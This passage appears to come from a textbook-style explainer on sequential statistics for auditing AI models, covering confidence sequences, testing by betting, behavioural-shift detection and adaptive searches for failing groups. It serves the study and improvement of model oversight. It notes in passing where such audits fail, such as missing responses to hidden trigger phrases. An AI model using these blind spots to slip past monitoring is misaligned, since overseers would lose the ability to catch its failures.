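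The looks form an index set, so the auditor can use a cut-off for the largest z-score over all of them. For ten looks, Pocock's cut-off is a significance level of 1.06% at each look, or 2.56 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction would require 2.81 standard errors, because it ignores the correlation between looks. In one of Pocock's examples, a cancer trial with five looks, the last p-value was about 4%. That would have been significant in a single planned test, but five looks require 1.58%, so the result was inconclusive. The method works only if the auditor decides on the number of looks in advance.

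### Intervals that stay valid at every look

Let $C_t$ be the interval that the auditor calculates after $t$ inputs, and let $\theta$ be the true value. An ordinary 95% interval and a time-uniform one make different promises:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{At each date:}\quad & \Pr\{\theta\in C_t\}\ge 0.95\quad\text{for every }t,\\
\text{Time-uniform:}\quad & \Pr\{\theta\in C_t\text{ for every }t\}\ge 0.95.
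\end{aligned}$$

The first promise allows a different 5% of audits to go wrong at each date, so over a long period nearly every audit could go wrong at some point, whereas the second allows only 5% of audits ever to go wrong. Intervals that meet the second promise form a *confidence sequence*. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that this promise is equivalent to 95% coverage at the time the auditor stops, under any stopping rule.

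They also give a simple formula. For scores between 0 and 1, it becomes

$$\bar Y_t\pm 0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t)+0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}},$$

where $\bar Y_t$ is the mean of the first $t$ scores. The table compares the half-widths of 95% intervals.

| Inputs so far | Normal, one look, rate of 50% | Hoeffding, one look | Confidence sequence, every look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 points | 13.6 points | 20.0 points |
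| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |

Howard and colleagues recommend more precise bounds in practice. One stays less than twice as wide as the normal interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

Part of the extra width guards against errors at sample sizes where the auditor will never check the results. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) makes the intervals narrower by guaranteeing them only between a first and a last look, for example between 1,000 and 5,000 inputs. The auditor can look as often as they like in that range. But the guarantee is a large-sample approximation, so an auditor should not rely on it for rare behaviours.

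### Testing by betting

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model's failure rate exceeds 10%, the auditor can use *testing by betting*. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces the idea to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of $W_0=1$ and bets against the null hypothesis, which here is that the chance of failure on the next input is at most 10%, whatever the earlier results. Before each input the auditor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 10, and after seeing the score $Y_t$ updates the wealth:

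$$W_t=W_{t-1}\,\big[1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-0.1)\big].$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of the bracket is at most 1, so the auditor cannot expect to make money with any betting strategy. Capping the stake at 10 keeps the wealth from becoming negative.

The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% test. *Ville's inequality* bounds the probability of a false alarm:

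$$\Pr\{W_t\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }t\}\le\alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the auditor stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The expected final wealth is still at most 1. Since the wealth is never negative, the probability of ending with 20 or more cannot exceed 1/20.

In the following example, the auditor starts with a stake of 2 and raises it to 3 after four inputs.

| Input | Stake | Score | Multiplier | Wealth |
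|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 5.30 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.71 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 50.8 |

The wealth passes 20 on the eighth input, so the auditor can stop and reject, or continue without increasing the risk of a false alarm. Each stake can depend on all earlier results but not on the score being bet on.

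The guarantee holds at every sample size and for every failure rate up to 10%, including for rare behaviours, where the normal interval is unreliable. But it may not hold when inputs are related. Suppose a model fails on every rewording of 10% of requests and on no others, and the auditor tests five rewordings of each request in a row. With a stake of 2, five failures in a row multiply the wealth by 172. There is a 19% chance that at least one of the first two requests fails, which is enough to cause a false alarm. The auditor can avoid this by placing one bet per request, on the average score over its rewordings.

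### The cost in power

Four of the eight scores above are failures. If the auditor had fixed the number of inputs at eight in advance, the exact binomial p-value would be 0.5%. The wealth of 50.8 corresponds to a p-value of $1/50.8$, or 2%, so the option to stop at any time weakens the evidence from the same data.

For a fuller comparison, suppose the null hypothesis is still a rate of at most 10% but the true rate is 30%. The binomial calculations give:

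| | Fixed design | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| Power with 25 inputs | 81% | 71% |
| Maximum inputs needed for 80% power | 25 | 31 |
| Average inputs used, with that maximum | 25 | 18 |

The auditor has to plan for about a quarter more inputs but uses about a quarter fewer on average, because clear cases end early. If the model meets the target, the audit usually does not stop early.

The betting column assumes a stake of about 2.2, which is the best stake if the true rate is 30%. If the true rate is 15%, the same stake makes the wealth shrink over time, even though the null hypothesis is false. The auditor usually doesn't know the true rate, so practical methods learn the stake from earlier results, which takes some extra data.

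### Detecting a change in a model's behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to check whether a model still behaves like an earlier version. For each prompt in a stream, the auditor:

1. gets one output from the old model and one from the new model;
2. gives each output a score between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity ($Y_t$ for the old model and $Y'_t$ for the new one);
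3. applies a function $f_{t-1}$ to both scores, where $f_{t-1}$ is a small neural network that the auditor has trained on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart;
4. updates the wealth,
$$W_t=W_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+f_{t-1}(Y_t)-f_{t-1}(Y'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}};$$
5. reports a change if the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, and otherwise retrains the network on all the data so far and continues.

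The network is a learned witness function. Its values stay strictly between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, so the wealth stays positive. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest expected difference $\mathbb E[f(Y)-f(Y')]$ over all allowed networks $f$. The maximum mean discrepancy is also a supremum over functions.

The number $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for small changes. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected multiplier is at most $(1+\varepsilon)/e^\varepsilon$, which never exceeds 1. The auditor therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reporting a change within the tolerance.

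Richter and colleagues saved ten checkpoints of each of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, as they removed the models' safety training. They ran 48 tests on each checkpoint, comparing its toxicity with the original model's using up to 2,000 samples per test. For Llama 3 8B, they detected the change in almost 80% of tests even at the checkpoints closest to the original, and they needed fewer samples for larger changes.

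To measure false positives, they compared each original model with itself, using up to 4,000 samples. In 24 runs per model, their test gave one false alarm for Llama and none for Mistral or Gemma. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch gave two for Llama, none for Mistral and two for Gemma. Four false alarms in 72 runs is about what a correct 5% test would produce, so this is weak evidence for their claim that repeated testing inflates the error rate. Both sides of each comparison answered the same prompts, which may have made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test conservative, as it was in Zhu and colleagues' comparison between graphics chips.

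They also fine-tuned Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the estimated effect of changing the model's sampling settings, and detected all five changes in every run. When they raised the tolerance above the estimated distance for one of these models, two settings still gave 3 detections in 24 runs. A test with a 5% false positive rate would give at least that many about 12% of the time.

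For translation, the tolerance was the estimated effect of adding worked examples to Llama's prompt. Nearly all of 32 runs detected the difference between Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, within 100 samples. With larger versions of both models, none of ten runs detected a difference within 600 samples. The tolerance was much higher for this pair because the worked examples had improved the larger Llama's translations almost to Aya's level.

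The tolerance is hard to set because the distance is hard to estimate. In a toxicity experiment, the estimates for two checkpoints kept rising as Richter and colleagues used more data, up to the full data set. They also warn that the test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a new response to a hidden trigger phrase that ordinary prompts do not contain.

### Opposite changes can still cancel

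The function $f$ takes only the score as input, not the prompt, so the test compares the two models' pooled scores. In the earlier example, model B scored 0 on every law question and 1 on every medical question, and model C did the reverse. Their pooled scores have the same distribution, so the expected multiplier is 1 for any $f$. If $f(1)=0.1$ and $f(0)=-0.1$, each law question multiplies the wealth by 0.8 and each medical question by 1.2. After one question of each kind, the auditor has 96% of the original wealth, so more data will not help the test detect the difference between the models.

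The auditor can fix this by giving the function the prompt, or at least its topic, as well as the score. The function could then return 0.2 for low scores on law and high scores on medicine, and $-0.2$ for the rest. Every question would multiply the wealth by 1.4, and the auditor would detect the change after nine questions. The proof of validity still holds for this larger collection of functions, but Richter and colleagues did not test this version. The function would have more to learn, so it would probably need more data when changes do not depend on the topic.

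### Searching for a group that fails

An auditor who finds a failure will want to try similar inputs next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler et al., 2026) shows how to test a hypothesis during such a search. The null hypothesis is that the model's accuracy is at least $\theta$ on every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of the population. In each round the auditor picks a group of at least that size, draws a random input from it and bets that the model will fail. If $\theta=85\%$ and the auditor suspects the group's accuracy is 65%, a correct answer multiplies the stake by $0.65/0.85\approx0.76$ and a wrong one multiplies it by $0.35/0.15\approx2.33$.

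The auditor can choose the group, the stake and the stopping time from all earlier results, without fixing a plan or a list of groups in advance. If every group meets the target, the probability of ever reporting a failing group is at most 5%. The auditor has to choose each group before seeing the next score, so every round tests the current guess on new data. In a fixed data set, a search over arbitrary groups cannot work, because the auditor could always pick out the observed failures.

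The hypothesis covers every group, including groups whose inputs have nothing in common except that the model fails on them. A model that always fails on 6% of inputs therefore violates the hypothesis even if those inputs are scattered at random. But the auditor can only make money by predicting failures, so a rejection is most likely when the failures follow a pattern. A rejection does not identify the failing group or estimate its accuracy.

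The random draw is also essential. Suppose a model answers 445 of 448 questions correctly every time and always fails the other three. The null hypothesis is true, because the model's accuracy is 87% even on the worst group of 23 questions. An auditor who guesses which three questions the model fails and tests only those could multiply the wealth by 4 each time, raising a false alarm when it reaches 64.

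### Results from small audits

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues note that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 test cases. Their experiments allowed up to 250 or 400 cases, though some ended after about 20. An auditor who already knew which group was failing needed 15 to 25.

A rough calculation from the growth rate of the wealth shows that so few cases can be enough to detect a severe failure but not a mild one. If the target is 85% accuracy and the auditor finds the failing group at once and chooses the best stake, rejection takes about 9 inputs when the group's accuracy is 50%, 42 when it is 70% and 330 when it is 80%. Finding the group takes additional inputs.

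The first experiment simulated a model's answers to 448 science questions, with its accuracy lowered in chemistry. A neural network predicted where the model would fail and chose the next question. This method detected the lower accuracy far more often than sampling evenly from known groups. The most powerful version also used earlier results to set the size of each bet, and divided its starting wealth between many possible starting times so that early losses did not use up the wealth reserved for later bets.

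In 100 runs with no failing group, no method reported one. This was an easy check, because the model had at least 85% accuracy on every question. According to the appendix, the auditor usually picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy. This breaks the rule about random draws, but these simulations could not reveal any harm from it.

The second experiment audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, and agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The target was 83%. The auditor did not know beforehand how accurate the system was in each category but learned to concentrate on the worst ones, and the same version of the test again had the highest power. These experiments compare ways of choosing inputs and do not measure the power lost relative to a fixed-sample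 test.

An auditor who finds nothing may want to declare that the model has passed. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues provide a second test for this that starts after a set number of inputs, 40 in most of their experiments. They prove that no valid test can usefully give this verdict earlier. Formally, passing requires only that at least one group the auditor picks after the starting point meets the target, so it means little if the search is weak. In the simulations, models with a real failing group often passed when the auditor searched badly. For passing to imply that no group fails, the budget must grow without limit and the auditor must be certain to find a failing group eventually if one exists.

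### Failure rates from a search

When an auditor searches for failures, the share of tested inputs on which the model fails depends on the auditor's skill as well as the model's behaviour, so it does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. In the clinical system, an auditor who settled on the worst category would see errors on about 42% of items, while the overall error rate was 12%.

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues applied to outputs, can also correct for an uneven choice of inputs if every input has a known, non-zero probability of selection. If the auditor draws input $i$ from a fixed list with $r_i$ times its probability in a uniform draw, the auditor divides that input's score $Y_i$ by $r_i$. A failure on an input that is ten times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform draw therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions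 on Language Model Updates* (2026) combines such weights with betting and lets the auditor change the probabilities after every draw. It also uses predicted scores for all the inputs and applies the weights only to the prediction errors, which reduces the noise if the predictions are good.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that very small sampling probabilities shrink the range of valid bets. Suppose an auditor wants to show that the failure rate is below 10%. With uniform draws and the largest possible stake, 29 passes in a row are enough. If some inputs are only a tenth as likely to be drawn, a failure on one of them counts as ten failures, and the auditor has to keep the stake low enough to cover that loss. With simple weights, the auditor then needs 299 passes in a row.

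If an auditor writes prompts as ideas occur to them, the selection probabilities are unknown and many inputs have no chance of selection, so no weighting can recover the ordinary rate. Even the test for a failing group then applies only to the kind of inputs the auditor tends to write. To estimate the ordinary rate, the auditor needs a separate random sample of real requests.
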